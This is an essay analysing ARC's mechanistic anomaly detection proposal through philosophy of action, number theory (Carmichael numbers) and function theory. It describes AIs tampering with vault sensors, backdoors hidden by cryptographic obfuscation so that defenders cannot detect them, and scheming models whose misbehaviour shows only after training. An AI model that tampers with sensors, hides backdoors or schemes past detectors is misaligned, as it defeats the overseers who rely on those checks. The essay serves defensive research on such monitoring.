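Both repairs try to ensure that the diamond's safety is among the causes of the sensor readings. Philosophers of action have found that having the right cause is not enough. In Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973), a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused exactly the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally.

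This is a deviant causal chain. Davidson also discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at an enemy and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The chain deviates outside the gunman's body, whereas in the climber's case it deviates between the wish and the movement. Davidson thought that an action is intentional only if its causal chain follows "the right sort of route", but he despaired of saying what that route is in the climber's case.

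The vault could contain a similar chain. Suppose the diamond's weight holds down a switch, and while the switch is down the camera shows a stored photograph of the diamond. The diamond's safety causes both the picture and the reading on the plate, as the two-sensor test requires. But a robber could replace the diamond with any stone of the same weight. Whether the test flags the picture before a robber does this depends on how π describes the route from the diamond to the camera. The picture passes if π has a single link, "the diamond is safe, so the camera looks good", but if π includes the light that travels from the diamond to the lens, it does not cover the photograph and the test flags the picture.

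The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a family of replies to Davidson that require an action to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way even if he had noticed that the rope was latched to his hips, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. By this standard, the photograph is a bad way to show the diamond because it would not change if the diamond became dirty or cracked. But a very good forger could make a false picture change whenever the owner expected it to.

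Others propose that the result must come about as the agent planned. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, replies that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and that plans, like novels, leave most details open. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she does. The gunman's plan likewise includes nothing about pigs, so the stampede does not contradict it.

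Keil objects to a further condition, that the cause must work "in the normal way", with scientists left to find out what that way is. Keil argues that the distinction between normal and deviant chains does not exist in nature, just as the distinction between a medicine's effects and its side effects does not. On this view, scientists could look for a physical difference only after someone had told them which chains were deviant.

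ARC is better placed because its overseers supply a set of normal cases and π is supposed to describe in detail how the network handled them, so π should have fewer gaps than a plan. Exact arithmetic also connects a network's weights and inputs with its outputs, whereas Davidson was pessimistic partly because he thought no strict laws connect beliefs and desires with actions. Keil's objection still applies to choosing which departures matter. A new defence and a doctored picture both depart from what happened on the trusted data, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which one is deviant.

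### Explanations that cite a goal

An explanation can also cite a goal and leave out how the result came about. For example, the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to. Matolcsi calls such explanations "teleological", though Christiano used the word for explanations that refer to training. Xu admitted to Filan that "the AI wanted it" does explain the result in a sense. But it explains the result equally well whether the AI worked honestly or tampered.

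ARC cannot simply ban goals from π. For example, Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, although he does not know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain most events in a world full of people and machines with goals. He never found out how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

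A step in the explanation π that cites the AI's goal could undermine the two-sensor test. The goal of getting good readings is a cause of both sensors' readings, whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the sensors. If π explained the sensors' agreement directly by this goal, the same explanation would cover both the trusted data and the tampering.

Christiano's reply to another objection suggests a partial answer. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's proposal, he says that an explanation covering both the trusted data and a bad case does no harm, as long as another explanation covers the trusted data but not the bad case. If π also contains the detailed route through the diamond's safety, the detector can use that route and ignore the shortcut.

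This answer fails if the network itself uses only the shortcut. Suppose the AI's plan is to hire a skilled crew and pay them if both sensors look good. The predictor may rely on the fact that such crews usually succeed, without computing whether they will guard the diamond or doctor the sensors. ARC wants π to contain as much information as the network does, but in this case the network's computation contains no more detailed route for π to describe. The network would make the same prediction for an honest crew and a dishonest one.

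## Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

In the hired crew case, the network had only one way of reaching its prediction, so a detector had nothing to distinguish. A different problem arises if a network produces good outputs by two different mechanisms, but nobody has a feasible way to tell which one produced a given output. ARC's criterion would then have a correct answer that overseers could not obtain.

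### Numbers that pass for prime

Christiano's best example, in ARC's 2022 discussion of distinguishing mechanisms, comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a whole number n is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Raise a to the power n, divide by n and keep the remainder.
3. If the remainder is a, the number passes. In symbols, aⁿ = a (mod n).

For n = 5 and a = 2, the power is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 5 passes. For n = 6 and a = 2, the power is 64, which leaves 4, so 6 fails.

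Primes pass for every a, and the test rules out most other numbers. According to *Primes*, part of an online textbook, 171 numbers up to 1,000 pass with a = 2, and only 341, 561 and 645 of them are not prime. With a = 3, 341 and 645 fail, but 561 passes for every a. Mathematicians call such non-primes Carmichael numbers.

This follows from the factorization 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ = 1 (mod p). So if a is not a multiple of 3, 11 or 17, a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 in all three cases, and a⁵⁶¹ = a modulo each prime. If a is a multiple of one of the primes, a⁵⁶¹ and a are both 0 modulo that prime. So a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

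*Carmichael numbers* states the general rule, Korselt's criterion. A composite number n (one with smaller factors) is a Carmichael number if and only if no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides it. A prime meets the second condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, whereas a Carmichael number meets it because p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of its several prime factors.

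There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. But Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved that there are infinitely many, with more than X^(2/7) below any sufficiently large X, as *Ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013) explains.

Carmichael numbers are rare, but they become a serious problem when someone searches for primes with a further property. Suppose we ask a program for a prime below 1,000 whose digits add up to 12. None exists, because any number with that digit sum is divisible by 3. But a program that relies on repeated Fermat tests will return 561, which is a Carmichael number. In the vault example, a good picture corresponds to passing the test, a safe diamond to being prime, and tampering to being a Carmichael number. If few plans keep the diamond safe and many tamper with the camera, a search for good pictures will tend to find tampering,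 even though it was very rare in the trusted data.

A better test, known as Rabin–Miller, exposes 561 by looking at the steps on the way to the result. With a = 2, repeated squaring gives these remainders on division by 561:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, because its square, 4,489, is 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1, because a prime that divides (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two brackets. Here the brackets are 66, which shares the factor 33 with 561, and 68, which shares the factor 17, so the calculation also gives the factorization 561 = 33 × 17. The test shows that 561 is composite for all but ten of the 560 possible values of a.

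### The conjecture

ARC's "plan A" in 2022 was to show that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of this was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

In its favour, he knew of no counterexample. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without anyone being able to detect it. Even Carmichael numbers, his hardest case, turned out to be easy to separate from primes.

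Another of his examples assigns workers to jobs. For two workers and two jobs, a two-by-two grid has random numbers where a worker can do a job and zeros where they can't. With a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc. It is zero if the workers can't each take a different job, but it can also be zero by coincidence, as when both can do both jobs and the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, so that 12 − 12 = 0. Drawing new random numbers separates the two cases, because a coincidental zero will almost certainly disappear.

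The first of Christiano's two reasons for doubt was that the conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks. He thought that a failure to find counterexamples was weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, especially when nobody could define "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Without a definition, mathematicians can hardly look for a counterexample, and ARC might be tempted to change the categories whenever someone offered one.

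The second was that a distinguishing procedure can exist without anyone being able to find it. Mathematicians knew Fermat's little theorem for more than three centuries before they had the Rabin–Miller test, in the 1970s. Rabin–Miller uses a fact about square roots that the Fermat test doesn't, and Christiano saw no obvious way to derive one test from the other automatically. If gradient descent found something like the Fermat test, overseers might be unable to find the procedure that tells its mechanisms apart, just as mathematicians lacked Rabin–Miller before the 1970s.

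Christiano wanted a general program that would take a model, an explanation of its behaviour and a short piece of advice, and produce a test that distinguishes the mechanisms. The advice might be, for example, to randomise certain parts of the calculation. If the advice were shorter than the description of the model, finding it might be no harder than training the model. But for the Fermat test, the program would have to rediscover a lesson about primes without being given any facts about numbers, which he called "a tall order".

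By 2026, ARC was emphasising a different hypothesis. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. This could be true even if the conjecture is false. For example, about one in 230 numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ passes the Fermat test, and the explanation is that about one in 230 of them is prime. This explains the pass rate very well, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular number that passed is a prime or a Carmichael number.

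### Whether these are two mechanisms

The conjecture could survive this example if primes and Carmichael numbers don't pass by different mechanisms. Both pass because no prime divides them twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p. On this description, a prime is the case with one factor. Christiano suggested investigating whether there is a precise sense in which these two mechanisms are not distinct, although safety and tampering are.

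The shared description is correct, but it doesn't explain why numbers pass as often as they do. Christiano knew of no way to estimate that frequency without first estimating how common primes are. Below a million, primes account for 99.95% of the numbers that pass for every a. If ε were 0.001, a plausibly good set of reasons could leave out Carmichael numbers but not primes, so ARC's rule would flag 561. The shared condition is also equivalent to passing for every a, which makes it too broad an explanation for a detector to use. "The cameras were in a state that produces a good picture" is too broad in the same way, because it also covers tampering.

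Counting two mechanisms therefore seems more natural. The example may still be a poor model of tampering, because a number has few parts whose behaviour a program could track. A predictor that forecasts a robbery presumably has to represent people, tools and cameras, so a detector has much more to examine.

Someone also objected that the Fermat test merely shows a lack of ability, since an AI can't be expected to recognise a kind of tampering it has never seen, and that better training data would solve the problem. Christiano replied that he was not worried about tampering the AI could not foresee, because nothing would lead a search to select it. He was concerned about a predictor that correctly forecasts a good picture by its usual methods, even though no part of its calculation shows whether the picture is genuine. The search could then select tampering that neither the AI nor its overseers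 could identify.

### What the backdoor theorems rule out

In their 2024 paper on backdoors, Christiano and colleagues proved results about a more precise problem, a game in which a defender must tell an original function from one that an attacker has altered. The altered function must differ from the original on a randomly chosen trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could pick any two functions that nearly agree and use an input on which they differ, and no defender could then do better than guess.

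With unlimited computing power, the defender's prospects depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For functions that say yes to every number above some cutoff, d is 1, because no cutoff says yes to 3 and no to 5. The best defender's chance of winning is

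max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by some factor that stays between two fixed limits. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender samples the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the input in question, and repeats this many times. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs misses the altered region at least four times in five. By the proof, the defender then wins with probability at least about 99.8%.

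This strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders that run in polynomial time. These defenders can defend any class of functions that they can learn efficiently, but some classes, admittedly contrived, are easy to defend and impossible to learn efficiently.

With decision trees, a defender can detect a backdoor without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, each test halves the number of inputs that continue along a given path. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. For an alteration to affect so few inputs, the trigger must go through at least 40 tests in the original and altered trees together, so at least 20 in one of them. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of going that deep in the original tree, so the long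 path is almost certainly in the altered one. The defender only has to count the tests applied to an input and report a backdoor if there are 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. But an unusual mechanism can look normal at every step. Thomas Read found an example using formulas built from "and" and "or". The original formula outputs 1 if the last two inputs are both 1. The altered one also outputs 1 if every input except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the altered formula has a part that is almost never active on random inputs, which a defender could look for. Read rewrote it to compute the same function, but with every "and" or "or" receiving each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. Checking the parts of this version one at a time reveals nothing odd.

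For circuits in general, the result is negative. A circuit here is a network of simple logical operations, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Most cryptographers accept both. The attack then works as follows:

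1. The attacker begins with a function that uses a secret key to give answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and obfuscates it.
2. When the trigger is drawn, the attacker makes a modified key that works everywhere except on the trigger.
3. The attacker writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result.

The two programs differ on a single input. On that input, one program's answer comes from the general rule and the other's comes from a special exception. The mechanisms clearly differ, yet an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

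This does not refute the conjecture if "efficiently distinguishable" requires only that a short, fast test exist. Checking whether the input is the trigger is such a test, and it is short because it needs only the trigger itself. But a detector needs a test that someone can find, and the theorem shows that a defender who has only the finished program cannot find one in a feasible time.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but finds it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with the secret key could easily detect the backdoor, which supports ARC's interest in watching training.

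The positive results may not carry over to treacherous turns either. A deceptive model's trigger is not random, because the model decides when to defect by reasoning about its situation. Training a replacement model could produce deception again for the same reasons. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, if one could recognise the part of a model that concludes it is still in training, but it had few examples of such defences.

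### A difference that nobody can use

If two mechanisms differ but can't be told apart in practice, ARC's criterion might be correct about what makes an output abnormal and still be useless to an overseer. The difference can be real even if no feasible procedure can reveal it to the overseer. 561 would be divisible by 3 even if nobody could factor it, and the vault's owner will notice the difference on opening the vault.

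Selected-effect functions can also be impossible to discover. The plates on a stegosaur's back may have helped it attract mates or lose heat. On Neander's account, their function depends on which effect selection favoured, and the evidence for that may no longer exist. The theory can still be a correct account of what functions are, even if we can never find out what function the plates had.

The biologist lacks evidence about the past, and no amount of calculation can recover events that left no trace. The overseer, unlike the biologist, has all the evidence but may lack the computing power to use it. A short hint, such as an attacker's key, could make up for that.

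The overseer's ignorance also matters more, because a detector has to pass or flag each output, while a biologist can leave the question of the plates open. And an AI that searches for good-looking plans may settle on exactly the cases a detector can't judge, whereas nothing is searching for fossils whose functions biologists will get wrong.

Christiano would not set the problem aside on the grounds that an AI isn't to blame for tampering it can't itself distinguish from success. He thought the concept of "knowledge" was too vague to support this argument, and that it would still be a catastrophe if an AI unknowingly took power from people.

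### If the conjecture is false

Christiano concluded that if distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable, any solution that works for arbitrarily capable AI must use something more specific about tampering than the fact that it is a different mechanism. He had two suggestions besides making the sensors harder to fool.

The first is to detect tampering that requires deliberate effort. Developers would improve the sensors until random actions had practically no chance of fooling them. A dangerous plan would then have to come from a process that makes tampering more likely, and overseers could check the process that proposes plans for signs of this. Carmichael numbers show why this might be easier than judging the finished plan. A random 100-digit number is almost never a Carmichael number, but one can be made by multiplying 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 when all three are prime. For example,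 k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who can see a program using this method can also see the factors.

A process could in principle propose successful plans without distinguishing between safety and tampering. Christiano saw this as the main obstacle, though he noted that the primes example does not easily extend to it. An AI could also build another agent to do the tampering. Christiano replied that if the second agent has to tamper deliberately, overseers may be able to detect that too, and that it would be a mistake to abandon an approach over such cases before solving the simpler ones.

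His other suggestion is to assume that the AI knows what is going on. An AI that identified human faces the way the Fermat test identifies primes would hardly have the concept of a face at all. Researchers might be able to show that the detailed understanding a capable AI needs is incompatible with lacking such concepts, then check whether their AI systems have that understanding. They could also monitor how hard it is to get an AI to answer questions about the world honestly, and treat growing difficulty as a warning. Christiano described this option as a vague catch-all. But he thought that even if the conjecture was false, such problems might remain manageable for a long time, perhaps even for AI systems well beyond human ability.

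## Why should a departure from the normal reason count as a fault?

Even if overseers had a detector that flagged an output exactly when a new mechanism produced it, they would still need a reason to treat the flag as a sign of a fault. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC wants to use explanations "to detect and address misalignment", but a new reason for an output is not in itself misalignment. For example, Xu wants AI systems to be able to put up a novel shield against meteors, which would protect people in a way that no trusted case does. Likewise, a widget that a factory holds back because it is unusual might be the best the factory has made.

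A departure might count as a fault because the model has failed to do what it is for, or because the output doesn't meet a standard the overseers set. Or it might matter only because the overseers' evidence about the model no longer applies.

### Authority from function

We call heart failure a malfunction because hearts are for pumping blood. If a model has a function too, perhaps an abnormal output is a malfunction in the same sense. The theories of Wright, Neander and Millikan seem to offer a standard for what counts as a malfunction. Garson holds that functions are a mind-independent part of nature, so whether an activity is a function or a malfunction does not depend on anyone's values or goals.

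But Garson calls functions "normative" only in the sense that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics generally mean the same, and they may all agree that a function alone doesn't imply anything about what ought to happen. If internal damage stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, the gland is malfunctioning. We need a further premise to conclude that a doctor ought to treat it, such as that Joe would be better off if it were treated.

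One of Garson's examples shows how wide this gap can be. Some evolutionary theorists conjecture that natural selection favours psychopathy, or features of it such as a lack of empathy, as long as it remains very rare. If they are right, a psychopath's lack of empathy is working properly, but everyone else still has good reason to guard against it. A review of *Normativity and Naturalism in the Philosophy of the Social Sciences* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a familiar account that classes organisms' behaviour as right or wrong by how well it promotes fitness. The reviewer calls this division "only a theorist's classification".

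The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies went further. In 2000 he argued that selected-effect theories cannot account for malfunction at all, although their defenders regard this as one of their main strengths. He repeated the argument a year later in a book, *Norms of Nature*. As Ed Brandon explains in a review of *Norms of Nature*, selection needs variation to work on, so Davies distinguishes hearts in general from the narrower type that selection favoured. The argument then runs as follows:

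1. A heart can malfunction only if it has the function of pumping.
2. It has this function only if it belongs to the type that selection favoured.
3. Pumping defines that type, because selection favoured those hearts for pumping.
4. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not belong to the type, so it has no function to fail at.

A heart that cannot pump still belongs to the general type "heart", but that type also includes hearts that selection did not favour, so the past success of the favoured ones sets no standard for the whole type. Davies concludes that we should give up the idea that traits malfunction. He thinks we call a heart defective because we have seen many similar hearts pump and have come to expect it.

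Glenn Parsons, in another review of *Norms of Nature*, objects to the step from 3 to 4. A theory can use a property to pick out a type without requiring every member of the type to have it. For the selected-effect theory to make sense, many hearts must have helped their owners survive by pumping, but not all of them need to have done so, or even to have been able to. Similarly, we can identify a football squad as the one that won the cup even if it includes a reserve who never played.

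Defenders can also point out that many defective hearts once worked. A heart that pumped for sixty years before disease stopped it had the selected property, and Davies gives no clear reason why it should stop belonging to the type when it fails. Hearts malformed from birth are a harder case. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene can leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart, but the organ is still recognisably a heart. This suggests that an organ counts as a heart because of its origin and development rather than how well it works.

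Paul Griffiths argues that biologists identify parts by homology, meaning shared ancestry, and not by selected function. *Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* (Capraru 2018) summarises a related dispute, in which Bence Nanay argued that the selected-function theory is circular because it uses types of trait to explain functions and functions to explain types. Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied that selection acts on lineages, such as the one that links your heart to your mother's. Nanay was not satisfied with lineages either, and descent alone is too broad, since your lungs also come from ancestors who had hearts. *Proper functions* tries to avoid the problem by offering a historical theory of individual traits that does not rely on types.

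Parsons's objection seems to defeat Davies's argument as it stands. But the objection doesn't show that a history of selection gives anyone a reason to care whether a heart pumps. Brandon suspects that any norm we apply to a heart that cannot pump comes from our own interests.

Malfunction is also a poor description of most of the cases that ARC wants to flag. In a failing heart, the usual mechanism has broken down. In an image classifier with a backdoor, the pathway that recognises airplanes may be intact but overridden by a second pathway that is also intact. A clever new defence of the diamond doesn't involve a breakdown either. We also can't learn what a network is for from the explanation π, which describes only how the network works.

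### Authority from the overseers

A simpler answer is that a departure is a fault because the overseers say so. They chose the trusted data, and Jenner defines the model's behaviour on those data as "normal" by assumption. A company can set standards for its products in much the same way, without a theory of natural functions.

Two overseers can then reach opposite verdicts on the same output of the same model. Suppose the vault's predictor relies on ordinary light during the day and on infrared at night. Ana trusts 10,000 hours of daytime video, while Ben trusts 5,000 hours from the daytime and 5,000 from the night. Nobody tampered with any of it. If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set of reasons for Ben's data has to include infrared, which explains half of the effect. The set for Ana's data can omit infrared, which explains none of the effect there. Ana's detector therefore flags a new picture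 taken at night, while Ben's lets it pass.

Neither of them has made a mistake, and nothing in the model makes one verdict correct. If a flag only means "these data do not cover this reason", they don't disagree, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But if it means that the model has done something wrong, they contradict each other, and we need a further reason to prefer one set of data.

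The standard also changes whenever the overseers change their data. Xu told Filan that if people add a sixth camera to a system with five, the AI will by default ignore it when choosing actions. What counts as a person being alive still depends on the mechanisms behind the first five. The overseers would have to supply new trusted data in which people are alive according to all six. Filan also asked about an AI that makes the people who watch the cameras healthier or better at noticing small problems, which might change how well their reports agree. Xu was not sure whether a detector would flag this. As a fallback, people could make all improvements to the sensors themselves. Xu thought slow changes would be manageable as long as the overseers could still check that everyone was alive after each one, and then retrain the AI.

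A more serious problem arises if the model behaved well for bad reasons in the trusted cases. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends whatever treatment its reviewers will approve. In every trusted case, the reviewers are right, so the AI recommends the right treatment. Later, a patient has a disease that the reviewers misunderstand, and the AI recommends a harmful treatment because they will approve it. The reason is the same as before, so the detector doesn't flag the recommendation. The allowance for bad reasons, ε, doesn't help, because it covers only reasons that explain a tiny share of the trusted behaviour, and this reason explains all of it.

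When a reader raised this kind of objection, Jenner agreed that it was an important difficulty. He thinks detectors need something more for cases that people cannot supervise, such as the ability to interpret what a model's components do.

A suspicious motive can also partly explain good behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal describes an AI that predicts honestly but thinks it may be in a simulation created to influence predictors like it. It makes reasonable predictions in ordinary conditions. If it decides at a key moment that its simulators are likely to introduce errors, it changes its predictions. Christiano expects a successful detector to flag the change. But the AI may have held its theory about the simulators throughout the trusted cases, when it caused no visible trouble.

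Jenner accepts that the trusted data may come from AI systems that are already scheming, in which case the detector would have to catch them when they first act on their plans. He says this "certainly feels scary", and that overseers would need to be highly confident in the detector to rely on it as their only defence. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to assemble training data that are diverse enough to be useful but contain no misaligned behaviour. Overseers can choose which data to use as the standard, but that choice does not make the reasons for the behaviour in those data good.

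### Authority from the limits of evidence

Xu's account of why the method should work suggests a more modest reading. He imagines developers who have tested an AI and found that it killed nobody. This gives them some confidence, but only about situations like those they tested, because the AI may act quite differently elsewhere. They would like to check its later behaviour directly, but a clever enough AI could defeat any check. In Xu's extreme case, the one person left alive is in a box with access to every sensor humans ever made, and still cannot tell whether anyone else is alive.

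The detector is supposed to extend the developers' original measurements to cases like this. They "fingerprint" the kinds of reasoning the AI used when they could check the results. If a later action comes from the same kinds of reasoning, Xu hopes, the earlier results apply to it as well. If not, they take the AI offline. The argument has two premises:

1. When the overseers could check, this mechanism produced good outputs.
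2. The same mechanism produced the new output.

Together, the premises support the conclusion that the new output is probably good. A flag means the second premise is false, so the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

Suppose a laboratory has checked a thermometer against a reliable one a thousand times, and someone then replaces its sensor with another type. The next reading may be perfectly accurate, but the earlier checks no longer give us a reason to rely on it.

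This is why it can be right to flag good behaviour. Suppose that an AI's usual mechanism has produced a million good outputs and no bad ones, so its failure rate is probably below three in a million, and that one new mechanism in a hundred is harmful. An output flagged for coming from a new mechanism is then more than 3,000 times as likely to be harmful as an output from the usual one. If an investigation costs $1,000 and an undetected harm costs $1 million, the expected loss from ignoring a flag is $10,000, compared with at most about $3 for an unflagged output. The overseers should therefore investigate every flag, even though 99 investigations in 100 will find nothing wrong.

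On this reading, a flag on a brilliant new defence of the diamond is correct, because the trusted data gave the overseers no grounds for relying on that defence. They still lose time checking something harmless, and the delay could do serious harm if a robber is at the door. On the other two readings, the flag would have wrongly marked the model as faulty. This reading also explains why Ana and Ben reach opposite verdicts, since they have different evidence.

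In Jenner's example, a flag leads to closer inspection. The owner of a small company made up entirely of AIs wants them to make money without breaking the law, and employs a human auditor. The trusted data come from periods when people monitored the company so closely that the AIs could not have fooled the auditor. Later, a detector checks whether the auditor's predicted approval has the same reasons as it did in those periods. If the reasons differ, the detector flags the case, and the auditor carries out a deeper audit than the owner could usually afford.

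This works only if a deeper audit can settle the question. If an activity is too complex to audit, Jenner suggests that the owner might have to treat anything suspicious as harmful, for example by training the AIs to avoid it. The AIs would then lose good new ideas along with bad ones, even though a flag is not evidence that a particular idea is bad.

The evidential reading also leaves the first premise unexamined. Both premises hold when the hospital's AI recommends the harmful treatment, because pleasing the reviewers did produce good recommendations in the trusted cases. The argument needs a third premise, that the mechanism works as well in the new conditions as in the old, and a detector of changed mechanisms does not check this. If the overseers describe a mechanism broadly enough, the second premise is true of anything the model does.

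Overseers can still have other evidence about an output after it is flagged. If a model uses an unfamiliar method to factor 561 as 33 × 17, the trusted data no longer provides evidence that the answer is right, but anyone can check it by multiplying the two numbers. Mechanistic anomaly detection matters most where no such check is available.

Finally, this reading doesn't explain what is bad about tampering. The owner of the vault objects to a doctored picture because the diamond is gone, not because the picture lacks support from earlier data. According to Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC's plan needs "something to align to" in addition to anomaly detection. This would be a mathematically well-defined function that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs or perhaps to states of the world. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this recently. He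 also describes anomaly detection as a way to find low losses that come about "for the wrong reasons". On the evidential reading, the detector can identify only different reasons, and overseers need another way to determine which are wrong.

### A slow model that defines the right answer

In ARC's simpler setting, an anomaly is any disagreement between a fast model, U, and a slow, trusted model, T. This seems to supply the missing standard. Matolcsi pictures T as reasoning in long written chains, while U is smarter and much faster but may be a schemer. For simplicity, he assumes that both models answer yes or no, and that training can make U agree with T almost always.

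Matolcsi says that this avoids any philosophical confusion in posing the question, because T determines what counts as an anomaly. It does so by replacing a question about reasons with a question about outputs. The two definitions give different verdicts in half of the possible cases:

| What U does | Original criterion | Comparison with T |
|---|---|---|
| Gives T's answer for the usual reason | Normal | Normal |
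| Gives T's answer for a new reason | Anomaly | Normal |
| Gives a different answer for the usual reason | Normal | Anomaly |
| Gives a different answer for a new reason | Anomaly | Anomaly |

In the third row, U might have made an ordinary mistake, which the original criterion would miss. The comparison with T therefore gives overseers a straightforward way to define error. But the second row includes the kind of case ARC began with. If someone doctors the vault's camera and the overseers ask whether a diamond will appear on screen, T and U will both correctly answer yes. To catch the theft, the overseers have to ask whether the diamond is safe, and they need a T that already answers this question honestly. The comparison also relies on the overseers' authority, because they decided to trust T. If U is smarter and corrects one of T's mistakes, the correction counts as an anomaly.

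Reasons still matter for finding the anomalies without running T. Since U solves the same problems as T, a detector could in principle predict T's answer from the right parts of U. It would find those parts using the matching that Matolcsi understood ARC to have in mind.

His chess example suggests how hard the matching would be. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a search just five moves ahead for each player covers nearly 600 trillion lines of play, and the full search follows every line to the end of the game. Without a match between that search and a fast chess program, he doesn't see how to explain why the two often agree, or how to detect when the program plays badly on purpose.

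He thinks more realistic cases are similarly hopeless. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T reasons at length in words. If both can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include what the search engine returns and how the people reply, so it can't be a precise mathematical statement about two networks.

Matolcsi concludes that even with a slow, reliable model, ARC would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples. He says most of ARC's theoretical work while he was there similarly assumed a slow but reliable detector of catastrophes. The definition of an anomaly is still as clear as it was before his objection, but if he is right, overseers who lack the resources to run T must return to comparing new outputs with trusted cases. They will again learn from a flag only that those cases don't cover the output.
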